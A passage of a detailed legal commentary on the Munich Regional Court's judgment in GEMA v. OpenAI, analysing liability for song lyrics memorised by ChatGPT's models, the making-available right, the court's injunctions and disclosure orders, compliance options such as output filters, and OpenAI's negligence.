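The comparison with *Ocilion* works best if the model itself contains a copy of the lyrics, because the memorised text then corresponds to the stored television recording that many people can call up. If a higher court decided that a model contains no copy in the legal sense, OpenAI could argue that there was no common copy to share and that each answer was made only for the user who requested it. That argument is weaker against the control test, which requires only the factual finding that the models had retained the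 lyrics and could return them, whether or not that counts as a copy in law.

*Ocilion* also concerned the limits of an exception, which is a narrower question than who makes a copy in general. A court can deny a commercial service the private copying exception without deciding that the service is the maker of the copy for every other purpose. The alternative reasoning therefore gives the result some support, but it would be a weak basis on its own.

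### Why private copying did not help OpenAI

Section 53 of the German Copyright Act allows individuals to make copies for private, non-commercial use. OpenAI invoked this exception, but it covers only natural persons, and both defendants are companies. Because the court had already decided that the defendants made the copies, it rejected the defence in a single paragraph (289).

If the court had found that the user made the copies, GEMA could have struggled to hold anybody liable for those on the user's device and in the chat history. OpenAI would not have made them, and the user would have had a defence. Someone who asks for the words of "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" to sing at a child's birthday party looks like a typical private copier.

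The user's defence would not be certain, however. Section 53 does not allow copying from an obviously unlawful source, and the court had already found that the models contained unlawful copies. But most users could not have known this in 2024, so the illegality was hardly obvious to them. GEMA also pointed out that companies using ChatGPT could not rely on the exception. The exception also would not have protected OpenAI against the separate claim that it had made the lyrics available to the public.

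The judges also denied the defence because OpenAI was making copies on a scale and with an intensity that did not fit the purpose of the exception. But the number of copies is large only if every user's copy counts as OpenAI's. If each user were the maker, a great many people would each be making one or two copies, which the exception allows. The argument from scale therefore assumes that OpenAI made the copies, unless a court adopts the economic approach of *Ocilion*.

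### Support and criticism among scholars

Among legal writers, the court relied most on Malte Baumann, Jan Bernd Nordemann and Jonathan Pukas for this part of its reasoning. Their article on liability for copyright infringements in the output of generative AI systems appeared in the German journal GRUR on 1 July 2025, four months before the ruling. The court cited it to support the view that infringing outputs have systemic causes, so their content is attributable to the operator, and that such open prompts cannot shift the infringement to the user.

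Both citations appear in paragraph 263, in the discussion of making available. The court cited the article again in paragraph 279, for the possibility of using EU case law to attribute copies. It cited no legal writing in the paragraph where it applied the control test. The article thus supports the broader idea that the operator is responsible for what its system produces, but the judges did not cite it for the criminal-law concept they used to reach that result.

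Feng, a doctoral researcher in Munich also writing before the ruling, takes the opposite view. Feng argues that providers are not direct perpetrators because the AI system produces the content and they do not actively generate it. Large models are opaque and serve many purposes, so a particular harmful output is hard to foresee and to trace to a human fault. Feng would therefore hold providers liable only if they negligently breached a duty of care, and that duty would depend mainly on whether they knew of the specific infringement.

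For a public chatbot, this knowledge would normally come from a notice sent by the rightholder or a trusted third party. The provider would then have to prevent the infringing output from appearing again, perhaps with a filter that detects text matching the training data. Feng acknowledges that users could easily get around such a filter. Providers of applications with an unusually high risk of infringement might also have to look for infringing output without waiting for a notice.

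Feng's best precedent is a Federal Court of Justice decision about autocomplete search suggestions. The court treated the search engine as directly responsible for the suggestions it displayed, but generally allowed orders against the operator only after it had learned of the violation. This shows that German law can attribute automatically generated text to a company and still make liability depend on notice. However, the case concerned personality rights, where courts commonly weigh competing interests, and the Munich judges did not discuss it in their reasoning on attribution.

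Under Feng's approach, OpenAI's duty to block the lyrics would probably have begun only with GEMA's formal warning about infringements, which came nearly two years after ChatGPT's launch. GEMA's earlier letter, from December 2023, concerned its objection to data mining. General knowledge that models memorise some of their training data would not have been enough to trigger the duty.

Feng's argument is more convincing for false statements about people or companies than for memorised lyrics. A provider can hardly predict every falsehood a chatbot might invent, but chatbots are known to reproduce text that appears often in their training data, and the provider is much better placed than the user to test for this. The analogy with hosts is also incomplete. A host escapes direct liability for content that someone else uploaded, but no one else supplied the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, so if neither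 OpenAI nor the user is the direct infringer, no one counts as having made the copy.

Since the ruling, much of the academic debate has concerned the copies inside the models. The criticisms that Förster collected in April 2026 include no direct objection to the control test. His slides cite Hofmann, who found the court's view of the copies in the model essentially convincing, and Peukert, who rejected it. One of Peukert's objections is also relevant to the outputs. He argued that the court had artificially split a single event, from the prompt to the output, into separate acts.

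If the prompt and the output are parts of a single act, the user takes part in the only copying that occurs, and it becomes harder to dismiss the prompt as a mere trigger. But a court would still have to compare what the user and OpenAI each contributed. In GEMA's chats, the user provided a title and a request, and the lyrics came from OpenAI's model.

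## Why did the answers count as making the lyrics available to the public?

ChatGPT's answers reproduced a lyric only when somebody asked for it. The right of making available applies earlier, because offering access is enough to infringe it. If a chatbot will return the words of "Junge" to anyone who asks, its operator may be infringing that right before anyone has asked.

Making the lyrics available to the public was a separate ground of liability for the outputs. The court used the German criminal-law test of control over the act to decide who made the copies, but it applied EU law to making available because Article 3 of the InfoSoc Directive fully harmonises that right (LG München I, para. 259). A higher court could therefore decide that users make the copies and still hold OpenAI liable for giving them access to the lyrics.

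GEMA argued in the alternative that, if the outputs did not amount to making the lyrics available, they were still a communication to the public in the wider sense because OpenAI played a central role in giving people the lyrics. The court did not need to decide this because the main claim succeeded.

### Who had access to the lyrics?

Under EU law, a communication to the public requires an act of communication and a public. For the act of communication, the Munich court relied on *Cordoba*, a 2018 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, for the rule that giving access is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. The court found that OpenAI had given access to the lyrics the models had memorised by operating the models and the chatbot. It added in paragraph 263 that OpenAI had also communicated the lyrics in the outputs themselves.

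Under the rule about access, GEMA did not have to find an ordinary user who had obtained a lyric. The disputed answers had gone to GEMA's own lawyers, but the lawyers' chats were evidence of what other people could get by asking the same questions. Some of those chats used custom agents, a paid feature, but paying users can also be a public.

Under EU law, a "public" means an indefinite and fairly large number of possible recipients. OpenAI denied that there was one. The judgment does not record OpenAI's reasons, but an obvious argument is that the system generates each answer for one user alone, in that user's chat.

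This argument largely fails under the EU test, which counts people who can access the same work one after another as well as at the same time. A film on a streaming service reaches a public even if every subscriber watches alone. The Munich court therefore asked how many people had access to the lyrics in the models. Practically anyone with an internet connection had access, since ChatGPT offered limited use without registration.

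This reasoning works only if different users can access the same lyric. If ChatGPT had invented a new text for each person who asked for "Bochum", those users would not have had access to a common work. But the court had already found that protected parts of all nine lyrics were recognisable in the outputs, and the right covers parts of a work as well as the whole.

OpenAI also offers users a public link to each chat, and search engines can index these links. GEMA pointed to them when it argued that altered lyrics could spread widely. The court did not rely on the links to find that there was a public. Had it done so, OpenAI could have argued that the user, not OpenAI, communicated the lyrics, because a link spreads only if a user shares it.

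Making lyrics available to the public also requires that users can access them at a place and time of their choosing. This requirement was easily met, because ChatGPT allows what the court called interactive transmission on demand.

### Were ChatGPT's users a new public?

However large the audience, EU law requires that the work either reach a new public, meaning people the rightholder did not have in mind when authorising the original communication, or be communicated by a technical method different from those used before. The Munich court found that the answers reached a new public and did not decide whether a language model is a different technical method.

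OpenAI argued that ChatGPT's users were not a new public. It maintained that the lyrics had gone online with the rightholders' agreement, so the rightholders had already made them available to everyone with internet access, including ChatGPT's users.

Google makes a similar argument in *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher's pending case before the EU Court about the Gemini chatbot. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Google argues that there is no new public because users could have read the original content online.

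GEMA disputed that the rightholders had agreed, but the Munich court held that the result would be the same if they had. It cited *YouTube II*, a 2022 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, for the rule that posting content on another website without permission reaches a new public. The Munich court said in paragraph 270 that this applies even more strongly to use by a model, but did not explain why.

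One good reason is that the rightholder loses control of the lyrics. A songwriter who publishes a lyric on a website can later take it down, but that does not remove it from another site or from a model. OpenAI told the court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn particular content. A filter might stop the chatbot from showing the lyric, but the songwriter cannot switch one on.

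GEMA also argued that a chatbot like ChatGPT replaces the original website, whereas someone who finds a lyric through a search engine still has to visit that site. This distinction works for full lyrics but is less clear for a search engine that displays long extracts on its results page.

### Did OpenAI act directly or as an intermediary?

OpenAI's plea for adjusted liability has some basis in EU law, which applies extra criteria to people who are only indirectly involved in a communication. The Munich court gave hosting platform operators and suppliers of hardware or software as examples, and cited several EU judgments, including *YouTube and Cyando* from 2021. The court said that the criteria are interdependent and that it is particularly important whether the provider plays a central role and acts intentionally.

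The court held in paragraph 264 that it did not need these criteria. OpenAI was responsible for the content of its models, and simple prompts were enough to retrieve it, so the company was itself giving the public access rather than supplying infrastructure for someone else's communication. The court added, citing a 2018 article by the legal scholar Ohly, that a direct act of use already indicates an infringement.

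Treating OpenAI as more than an intermediary is easier to defend for making available than for copying. On a video platform, a user uploads a film and the platform helps that user reach an audience, whereas ChatGPT's user is the audience. Someone who asks for "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and reads the answer at home has not communicated the song to the public. If OpenAI were only an intermediary, it would be hard to say whose communication it was assisting.

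The websites the training data came from may have published the lyrics first, but they had no part in ChatGPT showing the lyrics to its users, so it is unconvincing to hold them responsible for that.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar of the EU Court has since proposed an approach that leaves more room for precautions. His advice in *Like Company*, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), separates the question of whether a chatbot gives the public access from whether its provider carries out the use. On the second question, *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports that he considers the provider liable if the use is part of its business model or if it failed to take adequate measures to prevent the use.

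Under that test, OpenAI could rely more on its claim that its group had taken many measures to stop its models from returning training text. Under the Munich court's approach, such measures do not change the fact that the company acted directly. OpenAI could also argue that reproducing lyrics was not part of its business model, citing its description of the problem as a "rare bug".

However, Szpunar was considering Gemini, which collects information from the web in real time to improve its answers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In GEMA's chats, the lyrics came from OpenAI's own models. That gives the Munich court a stronger reason to treat the operator as a direct actor, even if the EU Court adopts a more lenient test for live web retrieval.

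### The fallback finding

The Munich court also decided that OpenAI would be liable if the criteria for intermediaries applied. In paragraph 265, it found that the company played a central role because users could obtain the lyrics with simple prompts only because the models had memorised them. The court pointed again to OpenAI's control over the models' design, data and training. It also considered the chatbot easy to use, since people only had to type a request rather than navigate folders or a menu.

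The court then found that OpenAI had acted in full knowledge of the consequences, because it had known since at least 2021 that its models memorised training data. Finally, the court treated OpenAI's commercial purpose as relevant, although EU law does not strictly require one.

The finding that OpenAI played a central role is persuasive, but it relies on much the same facts as the finding that OpenAI acted directly. A higher court might reject both findings if it thought those facts showed only general control over a technology.

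The finding on knowledge is more open to challenge, because knowing that models can memorise text is different from knowing that a chatbot returns these nine lyrics. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court found that OpenAI knew of the infringements themselves from GEMA's warning letter of 6 November 2024 at the latest. If a higher court treated OpenAI as an intermediary and required specific knowledge, liability for the period before the letter would be less certain.

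OpenAI would still have known of the specific complaint for nearly six months before it withdrew model 4 from ChatGPT in Germany. A court applying a knowledge-based test would then have to consider what the company did during that time to keep the lyrics out of its answers.

### Does the chatbot need a stored text?

OpenAI objected that it held no text ready for users to retrieve because, in its view, a model is not a database. Google argued similarly at the hearing in *Like Company*, saying that chatbots generate new text and do not retrieve stored articles, according to Courthouse News.

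The Munich court held in paragraph 262 that making a work available to the public does not require a fixed copy. Physical fixation is part of the reproduction right, whereas communication to the public covers using a work in non-physical form. For example, a live radio reading can communicate a poem to thousands of listeners even if nobody records it.

Access on demand is harder to imagine without storage. A listener cannot choose when to hear a live reading, and online services that let people choose the time normally keep a file on a server. OpenAI's objection therefore has some force as a description of how earlier services worked.

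A stored file matters to the public only because it lets people get the work when they want it. If ChatGPT can generate a recognisable lyric whenever someone asks, the absence of a separate text file makes little difference to the user. Similarly, a singer who knew all nine songs by heart and took telephone requests day and night would give callers much the same access, even without a songbook.

Like the control test, this part of the ruling could therefore stand even if a higher court decided that memorised lyrics are not copies in the legal sense.

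### What if the lyrics appear only some of the time?

OpenAI also argued that the content a provider holds ready must match the content users receive. It said there was no such match because ChatGPT's output is random and might include a real verse on one attempt and an invented one on the next.

The court replied that it is enough for the lyrics to be retrievable, so variations in the output do not matter. It added that the disputed answers were too close to the original lyrics to be lawful.

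This reply is incomplete because the rule from *Cordoba* deals with a work that people can access but may never choose to, whereas people may ask a chatbot for a work and still not receive it. The rule does not establish how reliable access must be.

Requiring ChatGPT to return the lyrics every time would be too strict a test for making them available. A website that loads only half the time still makes its contents available, because visitors can try again. Suppose each request to ChatGPT independently had a one-in-20 chance of returning a chorus. A user who asked 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If 10,000 people each asked once, about 500 would probably receive it.

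If the model reproduced the chorus only once in a million attempts, it would be difficult to say that ordinary users had access to it, even if a researcher could eventually extract it. The Munich court did not set a threshold. When discussing the copies in the models, however, it accepted in paragraph 189 that a work that is hard to perceive may not be publicly accessible even though a copy exists.

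The riddle that OpenAI devised to illustrate provocation is an example of such limited access. It contained 13 small tasks whose answers together formed lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". Whoever designed the tasks had to know those lines already, so the riddle did not give them to a public that lacked them. Simple prompts matter here because they show that people can reach a lyric if they know only its title.

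It remains unclear how often those prompts succeeded, and the court did not determine a success rate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025) presents as a finding that models reproduce memorised content consistently because the token probabilities are often close to 100 per cent, but paragraph 40 of the judgment gives this as GEMA's allegation. GEMA's second batch of chats is still good evidence of real access.

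Szpunar's proposed test may require more evidence on this point. According to Закон і Бізнес, he thinks the right of making available is generally infringed if a publication's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to relevant queries. Repeated outputs of the same lyrics would help GEMA meet that test. But OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent answers could be more effective than it was in Munich, particularly for songs where most of the text was invented.

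The public can also lose access to lyrics while the memorised text remains in the model. When Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked the newer model 5.1 for the lyrics of "Atemlos", the chatbot refused on copyright grounds and offered a summary or analysis instead. If such refusals work reliably, the public can no longer get the lyrics from the chatbot. But the model may still contain them, so an operator might stop making a work available and still be liable for a copy in the model.

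## What did the court order OpenAI to do?

The Munich court, LG München I, banned both the copies of the lyrics in OpenAI's models and the lyrics in the chatbot's outputs. The ban covers both because an operator that makes its chatbot refuse to show lyrics may still have them in its model. The court also ordered the two OpenAI companies to disclose figures about the infringements and to pay most of the costs of the lawsuit. These orders are in the operative part, at the head of the judgment. To enforce most of them before the appeal court rules, GEMA must provide security in an amount set by the court.

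| Order | What the court decided | Security for early enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | OpenAI must not copy the nine lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models | €200,000 |
| 1b | OpenAI must not copy them or make them available in a chatbot's outputs, including in altered form | €200,000 |
| 2 | OpenAI must disclose the number and extent of the infringements and its revenue | €40,000 |
| 3 | OpenAI owes damages, with no amount fixed | None set |
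| 4 | GEMA may publish the orders in a newspaper at OpenAI's expense | €20,000 |
| 5 | OpenAI must pay €4,620.70 in pre-trial legal fees, plus interest | 110 per cent of the sum enforced |
| 7 | OpenAI bears 80 per cent of the costs of the lawsuit and GEMA 20 per cent | 110 per cent of the sum enforced |

Order 6 dismissed the rest of GEMA's claims, and order 8 contains the security amounts.

### How far the bans reach

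If OpenAI breaks either ban, GEMA can ask the court for a fine of up to €250,000 per breach or for detention of up to six months. The judgment does not define what counts as one breach. If 100 users each received the chorus of "Atemlos", a court might count one continuing breach or 100 separate breaches, with a theoretical maximum fine of €25 million for the 100.

OpenAI had objected that the bans GEMA wanted were too vague, because they covered the lyrics "in part" and in altered form, and much wider than the infringements GEMA had documented. The court answered in paragraphs 133 to 136 that "in part" refers to parts of a work and that the Copyright Act itself uses the German term for alterations. Each ban also refers to actual infringements, either the copies in models 4 and 4o or GEMA's test chats. The judges expected OpenAI to work out from these examples what else it had to avoid. They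 thought listing every possible extract and alteration would be unmanageable, and saw no reason to make GEMA sue again over each new one.

The output ban therefore extends beyond the nine documented chats. If someone asked ChatGPT for "Bochum" and got a different verse from the one GEMA's lawyers received, or the chorus with a few words changed, OpenAI would probably be in breach. The bans cover only the nine lyrics, so GEMA would need a new lawsuit for any other song.

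The ban is harder to apply when a chat works differently from GEMA's tests. A user who pastes in a whole lyric and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling will get the lyric back, and the wording of the ban does not expressly exclude this. But the court held OpenAI liable because its models had supplied the words, so it would be odd to fine the company for returning a user's own text. Lyrics that ChatGPT finds through a web search are a less clear case, since the chatbot did not search the web in the test chats. A court would have to settle such disputes when GEMA applied for a fine, and until then OpenAI would bear the risk of misjudging what the ban covers.

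Order 1a prohibits copying the lyrics "in language models" and adds that this happened in models 4 and 4o. Klos (2025), in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, reported that the ruling applies only to those two versions, but the order's wording makes them examples of the infringement. A newer model that had memorised "Junge" would probably come under the ban too, though GEMA would have to prove the memorisation.

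The orders do not mention a territory, but the court noted that GEMA had sought protection only for Germany (paragraph 157). OpenAI provided the models from servers at several places in the European Economic Area, including one in Germany. If it hosted the models only outside Germany, it could argue that they no longer contained copies in Germany. That argument would not cover the outputs, which would still reach German users. In its July 2026 judgment against Suno, LG München I specified the territories: it separately banned storing the songs in a model in Germany and copying them in the United States for training. The orders against OpenAI contain no separate ban on training.

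### Why withdrawing model 4 was not enough

OpenAI had stopped offering model 4 in ChatGPT in Germany more than six months before the ruling. It could still face a ban, because German law presumes that someone who has infringed a right may do so again. According to paragraph 221, only a serious, permanent and unconditional promise to stop, backed by a penalty for breaking it, removes that presumption, and OpenAI had not given one.

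The court did not mention the withdrawal at this point, but its rule explains why the withdrawal made no difference. A company that stops without signing such a promise can start again without paying anything. Signing would have been risky for OpenAI, which told the court that it could not completely prevent its models from returning training text. In any case, the judgment records only the withdrawal of model 4, and GEMA had obtained some of the disputed answers from agents running on 4o.

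### Disclosure, publication and costs

The disclosure order requires each company to provide an organised list covering the period since it began offering ChatGPT in Europe. OpenAI had asked how the "number" of infringements differed from their "extent". GEMA explained that the extent includes how much of each lyric OpenAI had used, and the court accepted this in paragraph 139. The court also read "revenue" as covering all the companies' income.

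OpenAI called the order disproportionate. The court replied that GEMA needed the figures to calculate its damages, and that it could not see why gathering them would take exceptional effort. The figures for outputs seem harder to gather than the court suggested. ChatGPT saves registered users' chats, so OpenAI may be able to search those for the nine lyrics, but people can also use ChatGPT without registering. Altered versions of the lyrics would be harder to find than exact ones. OpenAI probably has no separate revenue figure for lyrics either, since subscribers pay for the whole service.

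GEMA may publish the orders against OpenAI within six weeks of the judgment becoming final. The court specified a quarter-page notice on the third page of the business section in a weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper. OpenAI argued that GEMA had no legitimate interest in publishing the orders. The court held in paragraph 296 that whether a model infringes copyright affects every author whose work developers have used for training, not only the nine songwriters. It added that OpenAI had not described any disproportionate harm from the notice.

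The €4,620.70 covers the cost of the lawyers' warning letter of November 2024. GEMA had claimed €5,049.70, based on a dispute worth €600,000. The court reduced the value to €480,000 because the letter had also demanded that OpenAI stop allegedly violating the writers' personality rights, and that claim failed. GEMA's 20 per cent share of the lawsuit's costs matches this reduction.

### Enforcing the judgment before the appeal

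GEMA can enforce the two bans and the disclosure order without waiting for the appeal court if it provides the security, which is €400,000 for the bans together and €40,000 for the disclosure order. The €20,000 security for publication has little practical use, because GEMA may publish only once the judgment is final.

The security protects OpenAI if GEMA enforces the judgment and a higher court then overturns it. OpenAI wanted a much larger sum, based on its income in Germany, arguing that a ban on copies in its models would force it to stop operating there. It calculated its lost profit for the roughly 18 months until the appeal hearing, plus the time the judges would need to decide.

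The court rejected this in paragraphs 314 and 315. OpenAI had also told the court that training a new model takes six months, and since a party has to limit its own losses, the court would have counted only six months of losses. It found even those unproven, because OpenAI had offered no evidence and had given only a flat percentage of its gross margin from subscriptions, without showing whether it had deducted the costs it would save.

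GEMA probably risks more by enforcing the judgment early than by depositing the security. Under German law, a claimant who enforces early is liable for the resulting damage if a higher court later reverses the judgment, and this liability can exceed the security. If OpenAI shut down ChatGPT in Germany and then won the appeal, it could claim far more than €400,000, so GEMA might reasonably prefer to wait. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court and doesn't mention any enforcement. It remains unclear whether GEMA has provided the security.

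### Would OpenAI have to leave Germany?

OpenAI argued that the bans would be disproportionate because it would have to consider withdrawing its service from Germany over what it called a completely minor aspect of the service's use. It pointed to ChatGPT's value for education, science and the economy, and the harm a shutdown would do to other people. It added that anyone could already read the nine lyrics online for free.

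German patent law expressly allows a court to refuse a ban that would cause the infringer unjustified hardship. The Copyright Act contains a similar rule only for other remedies, such as destroying or recalling copies. GEMA argued that this hardship defence does not apply to copyright bans. The court did not decide this point (paragraph 227) because it thought OpenAI had not shown enough hardship for the defence to succeed.

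The court said that a ban is always hard on the party it binds. It said the interests of third parties count only indirectly, and the public would not lose access to the technology because other companies offer it. OpenAI could also buy a licence. The lyrics were already online, but the court knew of no principle that allows someone to exploit a work without permission because somebody else has done so first.

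The point about other providers is the weakest of these. The court assumed that models without infringing copies, or with licences, would remain on the market, but named none. Rival models trained on similar web data may well contain the same songs, since, as the court itself said, nobody can yet fully prevent models from reproducing training text.

The licence is a better answer, and part of it comes from OpenAI's own argument. OpenAI separately accused GEMA of abusing its rights by suing only to impose an unlawful licensing scheme. It argued that a collecting society has no genuine interest in stopping a use and must grant licences on reasonable terms. If OpenAI can demand such a licence, it's hard to see why nine lyrics should force it out of the country. The court rejected the abuse plea in paragraph 224, holding that a collecting society has an interest both in licensing its members'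 works and in stopping anyone who uses them without a licence.

After the ruling, however, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Klos that the decision covered only a few lyrics and made no difference to its millions of German users. This could be consistent with its threat to leave if OpenAI expected GEMA not to enforce the judgment before the appeal. Otherwise, the statement suggests that leaving was a worst case OpenAI did not expect.

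### Six months' grace and payment instead of a ban

OpenAI also asked for at least six months to comply because of the development work involved. German courts can grant such a period when an immediate ban would be disproportionately harsh and the rightholder can reasonably tolerate a delay.

The court refused to give OpenAI a grace period to comply with the order (paragraph 229). OpenAI had received GEMA's warning letter about a year before the ruling, which by OpenAI's own estimate was enough time to train a new model twice.

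Refusing OpenAI a grace period was harsh in one respect. The court accepted that no higher court had settled the main legal questions and that scholars disagreed about them, yet it expected OpenAI to start replacing its models as soon as GEMA complained. But a company that keeps using a work after a complaint chooses to take the risk that the complaint is justified, and a grace period would have moved part of that risk to the songwriters.

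Finally, OpenAI proposed to pay compensation instead of stopping the infringement. Section 100 of the Copyright Act allows this if the infringer acted neither intentionally nor negligently and would suffer disproportionately large damage by complying. The court rejected the proposal because it found that OpenAI had been at least negligent. That finding also supports OpenAI's liability for damages.

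### Altered lyrics under the songwriters' names

GEMA lost only its claim about the songwriters' names. ChatGPT had mixed real lines with invented ones and then named the song's writer when the lawyers asked. GEMA argued that attributing the invented lines to the songwriters was a false statement of fact and violated their general right of personality. It also warned that such errors could spread, because people use ChatGPT as a source of information.

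Klos described this claim as one about using the lyrics as training data. According to the judgment, it concerned only the chatbot's answers.

The misattribution claim failed on the facts for "36 Grad" and "Junge". ChatGPT had named the bands that perform them, 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte, instead of the lyricists. This was also wrong, but ChatGPT had not attributed anything to the lyricists.

For the other seven, the court held in paragraph 305 that the right of personality protects people from having someone else's work attributed to them, citing a 1989 Federal Court of Justice decision involving the painter Emil Nolde. ChatGPT's answers, however, were altered versions of the writers' own lyrics, and copyright law has separate rules against distorting an author's work.

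The court saw no need to extend the right of personality to cover the attributions. They affected the writers only in their professional lives, where the right protects them mainly against serious consequences such as stigma or social exclusion, and the court found none here.

GEMA's alternative argument relied on § 13 of the Copyright Act, under which authors decide whether and how their name appears on their work. The court replied in paragraph 307 that OpenAI was not allowed to use the altered lyrics at all, so there was no reason to separately ban the use of the authors' names. A ban on the name alone is useful to an author who must or wants to accept an altered version but does not want to be associated with it. Because OpenAI was already not allowed to use the altered lyrics, the court also did not decide whether the invented lines unlawfully distorted the songs.

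GEMA's success on copyright therefore weakened its claim about the names. The court treated each answer as a version of the original because real lines were recognisable in it. If ChatGPT had invented an entire song and attributed it to Reinhard Mey, there would have been no copying, and the attribution would have looked much more like the Nolde case. "Männer" comes closest to this, with four accurate lines and much invented text. If a higher court decided those four lines were too ordinary to protect, the reason for rejecting the personality claim over that song would be weaker, but GEMA would still have to show a serious effect on Grönemeyer.

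### How could an operator comply?

The output ban is the easier one to satisfy. OpenAI could store the nine lyrics in a filter that compares each answer with them and blocks matches. An exact comparison would miss altered versions, which the ban also covers. A looser one would block harmless text, such as answers about flying that use the phrase "über den Wolken" ("above the clouds"). Matching only longer passages in their original order would avoid most of this, but might miss short extracts such as the four lines from "Männer".

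No filter is likely to catch everything, but OpenAI would not necessarily be fined for every failure, because German courts impose such fines only where the company is at fault. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable precautions, though it would find it difficult to excuse leaving a known gap open.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. One of the five measures in its copyright chapter deals with infringing outputs. Companies that sign promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service. The other measures cover a copyright policy, lawful collection of web data, respect for rightholders' objections to data mining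 and a contact point for complaints. A company could keep all these promises and still have the lyrics in its model, so following the code would not be enough to comply with order 1a.

In the Suno case, GEMA also argued that Suno's safeguards dealt only with the reproduction of songs in outputs and did nothing about memorisation.

OpenAI told the Munich court that it also adjusts a model's parameters after training so that the model avoids unwanted outputs. Unlike a filter, this changes the model itself. It may still not satisfy order 1a, because the court held in paragraph 189 that a copy can exist even if retrieving it requires special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. If the adjustment only makes the model less likely to return a lyric, the copy may remain in the model.

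Effective output controls could make the ban on copies in the model hard to enforce, because GEMA would have trouble proving a breach. It won this case by comparing the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers, which it could not do if ChatGPT never showed the lyrics. The statistical methods that the court mentioned as an alternative require access to the model's probabilities.

To keep the lyrics out of a model, the developer has to act before or during training. GEMA claimed that models memorise at least 1 per cent of their training data, but the court made no finding on that figure. Since researchers suspect that repetition is a main cause of memorisation, GEMA suggested that OpenAI remove duplicates effectively from its data before training. This would reduce the risk for a hit song, but copies on different websites are seldom identical. One site may print guitar chords between the lines and another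 may write out the chorus each time, so a search for exact duplicates would miss many copies.

For nine known lyrics, OpenAI could go further and remove every copy it can find before training a replacement model. It would also have to stop using the old model, which OpenAI says cannot unlearn them. This would be much harder for all the works that GEMA represents, because OpenAI would first need a reliable list of them and their texts.

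A licence is the only one of these options that would let OpenAI keep an existing model unchanged. Both bans apply only to uses without GEMA's consent, so a licence would resolve the problem for both the models and the outputs. GEMA said in *Europe's first AI policy lawsuit*, a statement about the September 2025 hearing, that it already offered AI companies a fair licensing model. But according to paragraph 224 of the judgment, GEMA had clarified that this model covered musical songs and not the nine lyrics in dispute, and it had not offered OpenAI any particular licensing model. The court thus pointed OpenAI to a licence whose price and terms were still unknown.

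## What does OpenAI owe in damages?

Order 3 declares that the two companies must compensate GEMA for all past and future harm caused by the copies in the models and the lyrics in the outputs. The court did not set an amount. It is to be based on figures that the companies must disclose (LG München I, paragraph 294).

The judgment doesn't set an amount for damages, though some press reports gave the impression that it did. The day after the ruling, Davis (2025) reported for TechCrunch in *Court rules that OpenAI violated German copyright law* that OpenAI had to pay "an undisclosed amount of damages", which sounds as if the judges had set a figure and kept it secret. The sums in the judgment, such as the legal fees for GEMA's warning letter, have other purposes. Any fine for breaking the bans would go to the state.

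German courts can declare liability in this way when a claimant cannot yet calculate its damages. GEMA could not calculate its damages without OpenAI's figures.

The songwriters, not GEMA, suffered some of the harm, because GEMA acquired the exclusive AI rights to these lyrics only in late 2024. In the agreements granting those rights, the songwriters also assigned their damages claims to GEMA. OpenAI objected that they had assigned only existing claims, while GEMA also wanted a ruling on future harm. The court held in paragraph 153 that GEMA could sue on the assigned claims, but did not discuss future harm separately. The likely answer to OpenAI's objection is that infringements since late 2024 harm GEMA directly, as the holder of the exclusive rights.

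In the Suno case, the same chamber banned the use of all six pieces of music but declared damages for only four. The other two appear to be "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", which share a co-composer with whom GEMA had no such agreement. The OpenAI case has no such gap.

### Was OpenAI negligent?

Under § 97(2) of the Copyright Act, an infringer owes damages only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The judgment cites § 97(1), which covers injunctions, but the court did apply the fault requirement. It referred back to the passage rejecting OpenAI's offer to pay instead of stopping the infringement, where it had already examined fault.

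The standard is strict, and anyone who uses a protected work has to check carefully and make sure that they may do so. The court found in paragraph 232 that the companies had been at least negligent and left open whether they had acted intentionally. Intent should not affect the amount, since German copyright damages compensate the rightholder and do not punish the infringer.

The court concluded that the defendants had known since 2021 at the latest that their models memorised training data and could therefore infringe copyright. The main evidence was a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training text from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. More than 600 of the samples they examined matched the training data word for word, and OpenAI's parent company confirmed the matches for them. One of the researchers worked for the parent company when the study came out. In 2023, Nasr and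 colleagues extracted a considerable amount of memorised text from a later model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and told the parent company before they published.

As the court described them, neither study concerned models 4 and 4o or any of the nine lyrics, so the studies cannot prove that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would return the words of "Junge". But negligence does not require that knowledge, only that a careful company would have foreseen infringements of this kind and that OpenAI did too little to avoid them.

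The finding is sound under that standard. OpenAI knew that its models could retain text word for word, and it had trained them on lyrics without a licence. It could also have run the test that GEMA's lawyers later ran.

However, the court did not explain why the parent company's knowledge counted as the defendants' own. The researchers had dealt with the parent, which GEMA did not sue. This gap matters most for the Irish company, although the 2021 study had been public for about two years when that company took over ChatGPT in Europe.

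The court also did not consider OpenAI's precautions against reproducing training text when it discussed fault. If those precautions were as good as the technology allowed, a higher court might find that a careful operator could not have prevented the remaining outputs. This argument would be weaker for the copies in the models, since OpenAI chose to train on the lyrics without a licence. It would also be hard to defend for the period after GEMA's warning letter of November 2024, when OpenAI knew about the specific infringements.

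GEMA relied on the 2021 study again in its case against Suno, arguing that Suno had known, or should have known, about memorisation since 2021. The study is much better evidence against OpenAI because it tested OpenAI's own model.

### Why unsettled law was no excuse

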